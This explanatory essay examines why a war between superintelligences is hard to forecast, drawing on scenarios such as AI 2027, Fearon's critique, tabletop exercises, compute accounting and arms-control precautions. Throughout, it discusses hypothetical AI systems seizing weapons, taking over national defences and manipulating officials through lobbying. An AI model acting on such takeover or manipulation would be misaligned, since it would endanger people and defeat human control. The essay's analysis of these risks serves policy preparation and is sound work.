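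A single chain can also miss some of the ways an assumption could come true. If there is a 30% chance that a government hands its weapons to an AI, and a 30% chance that the AI takes them if the government doesn't, the AI has a 51% chance of getting them. A forecaster who imagined only the handover would estimate 30%. The chain also leaves out some wars entirely, such as one that starts with an attack on a data centre before anyone has finished a superintelligence. Three independent routes to war with a 10% chance each would give a 27% chance of at least one war. Someone can therefore consistently think a war between superintelligences is unlikely without thinking the same of a war over superintelligence.

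Vivid detail tends to raise estimates of how likely a war is. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says that a scenario feels more pressing or real to readers than an abstract argument. This helps a warning get noticed, but specific details are easy to get wrong. In Zweibelson's story, for example, the American AI takes over its country's defences on 27 May 2030. If there were a 10% chance of one such war in the 2030s, and every day were equally likely, the chance of it starting on that day would be about one in 36,500.

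In AI 2027, the AI gets its way through office politics and lobbying, because Kokotajlo and colleagues weren't sure that a superintelligence could talk a typical person into betraying their country. They think the plot would still make sense if the AI were no better at politics and lobbying than an ordinary corporate lobbyist. If they're right, the forecast deserves more trust than one that depends on superhuman persuasion.

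### Predicting a stronger player

A beginner who watches a grandmaster play a weak opponent can't predict the moves but can predict the winner. Under the usual chess rating formula, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91%. People who expect a superintelligence to defeat humanity are making this kind of prediction, and it is a reasonable kind to make. It doesn't help with a war between two superintelligences. If they are equally strong, the formula gives each of them 50%, no matter how much better they both are than any human.

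A contest between strong players can still have a predictable outcome if good play tends to lead to the same result. The best chess programs, for example, mostly draw with each other from the normal starting position. People who expect superintelligences to settle are, in effect, predicting a draw. But even a beginner at chess knows the same rules as the program, while nobody yet knows what a superintelligence could do, for example whether it could bind itself to a promise or find every submarine.

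Rendall and colleagues draw on the writers Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh, who think a superintelligence would have powers that people have traditionally ascribed to gods. Humans speculating about whether it could disarm a nuclear deterrent might be like gorillas pondering how humans could defeat them. Gorillas might guess that they would lose, though they couldn't imagine a rifle. A war between two groups of humans would puzzle them much more, because they would have no idea what it was about, who was winning, or whether the fighting would reach their forest.

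The comparison overstates the problem, because humans know some physics and mathematics, and these limit any intelligence. Fearon gives the example of a general who privately tosses a coin to choose where to attack. No AI can know the answer before the order goes out. He also says no AI could predict many months ahead whether it will rain in Beijing on a particular day, because the result depends on too many small causes that nobody can observe. He says the same of whether the United States and China will be at war in 2028. He also cites Edward Geist, who argues that combining sensor data well enough to find every enemy nuclear weapon may be beyond any computer.

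A superintelligence could still offer probabilities, but Fearon argues that forecasts of an unprecedented war have to come from models full of untested assumptions, so people would struggle to tell whether the superintelligence's forecasts were better than their own or badly misleading.

The combatants would therefore be unable to foresee much of their own war, but this uncertainty wouldn't necessarily lead them to fight. In Fearon's bargaining model, rivals can fail to find a deal they both accept when they disagree about who would win, and two equally unsure systems might well agree on the odds.

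### Where the forecasters lose confidence

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at everything during 2027. The forecasters trust their forecast much less after 2026, and think this progress could plausibly happen up to roughly five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from ten weeks to five years. If it took ten weeks, the leader would finish the transition before a rival six months behind had started it, but if it took five years, the rival would usually have a system not far behind the leader's.

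Some of this uncertainty comes from human decisions. The tabletop exercise based on AI 2027 starts in April 2027, when, in the story, an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen it. Its designers chose that moment because it is the last one that feels to them anything like a robust prediction. After it, they expect major governments to consider extreme moves. The forecast therefore becomes shaky several months before any AI in the story is superintelligent.

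A scenario's ending also depends partly on what the forecaster is able to write. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* expresses uncertainty about whether the AIs' deal was more likely to hold or to collapse into world war, and it presents the peaceful branch largely because that was easier to model. Gatlen, starting from the premises of AI 2027, suggests that its two AIs might prefer fighting to the uncertainty of building a successor.

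Writers can reasonably choose a peaceful branch because wars are harder to work out, but readers then shouldn't judge the odds of war by counting endings. If war and peace were equally likely but writers chose the peaceful branch nine times out of ten, three scenarios in a row would all end peacefully 73% of the time.

### Can anyone define superintelligence?

Fearon thinks such a war is hard to predict partly because the term "superintelligence" is unclear. He doubts that anyone can usefully define it yet, and he calls "vastly exceeds human capabilities" a placeholder.

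Fearon worries about a style of argument he calls "AGI Calvinball", after the comic-strip game in which the players make up the rules as they go. Whenever somebody suggests a countermeasure, the imaginary AI gains a new power that defeats it. For example, if the countermeasure is to smuggle in bombs, the AI can catch every one, which Fearon says would be a remarkable ability.

Fearon argues that if an AI can have any power that physics allows, the threats are endless and there is no way to protect against them. The only rational policy would then be to destroy all work on AI everywhere, by force if necessary. Racing to build it first wouldn't make much sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with such powers. He thinks it is more productive to ask what a superintelligence could not do, and his examples of the coin and the weather come from that question.

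Rendall and colleagues suspect him of using the difficulty of definition to discount the threat. They reply that viruses were once hard to conceive of too, which didn't make them improbable. They add that the possible harm is so great that even someone who thinks the warnings are probably unfounded would be foolish to ignore them.

People who had never heard of a virus still had centuries of experience with epidemics, so they could judge roughly how often disease would strike. Nobody has comparable experience of superintelligence. The virus example is a good reason not to put the probability near zero just because the scenario is strange, but it doesn't help in choosing a higher number.

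A definition can also let people recognise something without explaining what it will do. People could have defined a superhuman chess program as one that beats every human player long before anyone could build one. Similarly, a long series of contests could establish whether an AI far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. But a military planner would need to know everything the AI could do in a war, and the results wouldn't fully show that. Fearon's objection is therefore a weak argument against the claim that superintelligence is coming, but a strong reason to doubt detailed descriptions of how it would fight.

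### Planning without a reliable forecast

People can prepare for dangers they don't understand. In 1377 the city of Ragusa, now Dubrovnik, began isolating travellers who came from places with plague, about five centuries before anyone identified the bacterium that causes it.

Conditional forecasts, which estimate how likely one event is if another happens, are one way to make progress. Suppose two experts both put the chance of a war between superintelligences at 5%. One thinks there is a 10% chance that two states will have such systems at once, and a 50% chance that the systems would then fight. The other thinks there is a 50% chance of two such systems and a 10% chance of a fight. Asking only for the overall figure would miss this disagreement. The first expert would be most alarmed by news that a second state was catching up, while the second would already half expect that and care more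 about whether the two systems could enforce a treaty.

Delaney's review of deterrence against superintelligence similarly goes through the argument premise by premise and collects the strongest reasons for and against each, including some that Delaney doesn't endorse. A reader can then reject one premise and see what remains of the argument.

*What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* argues that much of its story would unfold similarly in 2030 or 2035, because it depends more on how fast AI improves than on when superhuman AI arrives. If that is right, believing that 2027 is far too early is not reason enough alone to dismiss the rest of the scenario.

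Tabletop exercises are better for finding possible outcomes than for estimating their odds. The AI Futures Project found that running them forced its forecasters to be much more concrete than people usually are in discussions, and it compares the work to the US military's war games about Taiwan. But the roughly 25 exercises behind AI 2027 are a small sample. Even if each were a perfect simulation and none ended in war, the true chance of war could still be as high as 11%, at 95% confidence. Real exercises are far from perfect, since people have to play the superintelligences.

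Software can run many more games than people can. *AGI Multi-Agent Alignment Simulation* describes a simulated race between four leading AI companies. The simulation produced several patterns that Avin and colleagues had observed in 2024. For instance, races were destabilising, and supply chain disruptions slowed AI without stopping it. This is mild support at best, because whoever builds a simulation decides much of how its companies behave.

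Early warning signs are useful only if governments have prepared a response. Miles Brundage argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that hotlines may be too slow for a war between automated systems unless governments invest in them beforehand. The superpowers saw the need for a nuclear hotline and set one up only after the Cuban missile crisis. Brundage suggests countries could tell each other about major new models before releasing them and arrange visits between their AI laboratories.

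Inspectors could also keep accounts of computing power. If they know how many chips a country has and how fast each one runs, they can work out the most computing it could have done. If its chips could do 100 units of work in a month and it can account for 92, a secret project could have used at most 8. An unexplained rise in this "dark compute" would be a warning. The method depends on finding the chips. Rendall and colleagues also expect better algorithms eventually to let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which would make such accounts much less useful.

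Warnings are risky because they might lead a government to attack. Monitoring is probably safer if both sides have agreed in advance what a signal means and can respond without force.

Planners can also test a policy against several futures instead of relying on one. *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, from the Centre for Future Generations, includes a plateau scenario in which developers turn to smaller, cheaper models that run locally. The Centre acknowledges that its placement of each scenario by speed and concentration of progress is approximate. Even so, planners can see that a treaty limiting giant training runs would achieve little in a plateau, while better protection for hospitals and power grids against hackers would still be worthwhile.

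The decision to take a precaution that needs few resources may be the same whether the chance of war is 3% or 33%. Suppose a war would do 1,000 units of damage, and measure the resources for precautions in the same units. A hotline that takes 1 unit and cuts the chance of war by a tenth is worth having if that chance is above 1%, so either estimate justifies it. A measure that takes 50 units and halves the chance is worth having only if the chance is above 10%, so the disagreement over the five assumptions matters a great deal for that decision. A version of Fearon's complaint applies to this reasoning, because anyone who imagines a destructive enough war can use it to justify any precaution. It also leaves out the risks that some precautions create.

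Some measures seem useful in most of the futures that people take seriously. Fearon recommends making nuclear forces harder to destroy. If states avoid the more dangerous ways of doing this, it would help against an AI-designed first strike and would also calm a crisis in which no AI was involved. Brundage thinks the United States and China share an interest in keeping the most capable models away from terrorists and smaller states. Rendall and colleagues think joint research on AI safety might succeed even if other initiatives fail. Racing to build superintelligence first is much riskier, since it would work only if the leader can control what it builds and nobody attacks before it is ready.

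Much of this preparation has to begin before anyone can be sure it is necessary. In *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, governments can verify their treaty only because people had already invested in the technology, and writing it made the author more convinced that such work matters. Brundage notes that past arms-control agreements took years of negotiation and research into verification. If AI improves at the fastest rate the AI Futures Project considers plausible, a government that waits until AI can do most of a research engineer's job may have about ten weeks to negotiate an agreement and work out how to verify it.
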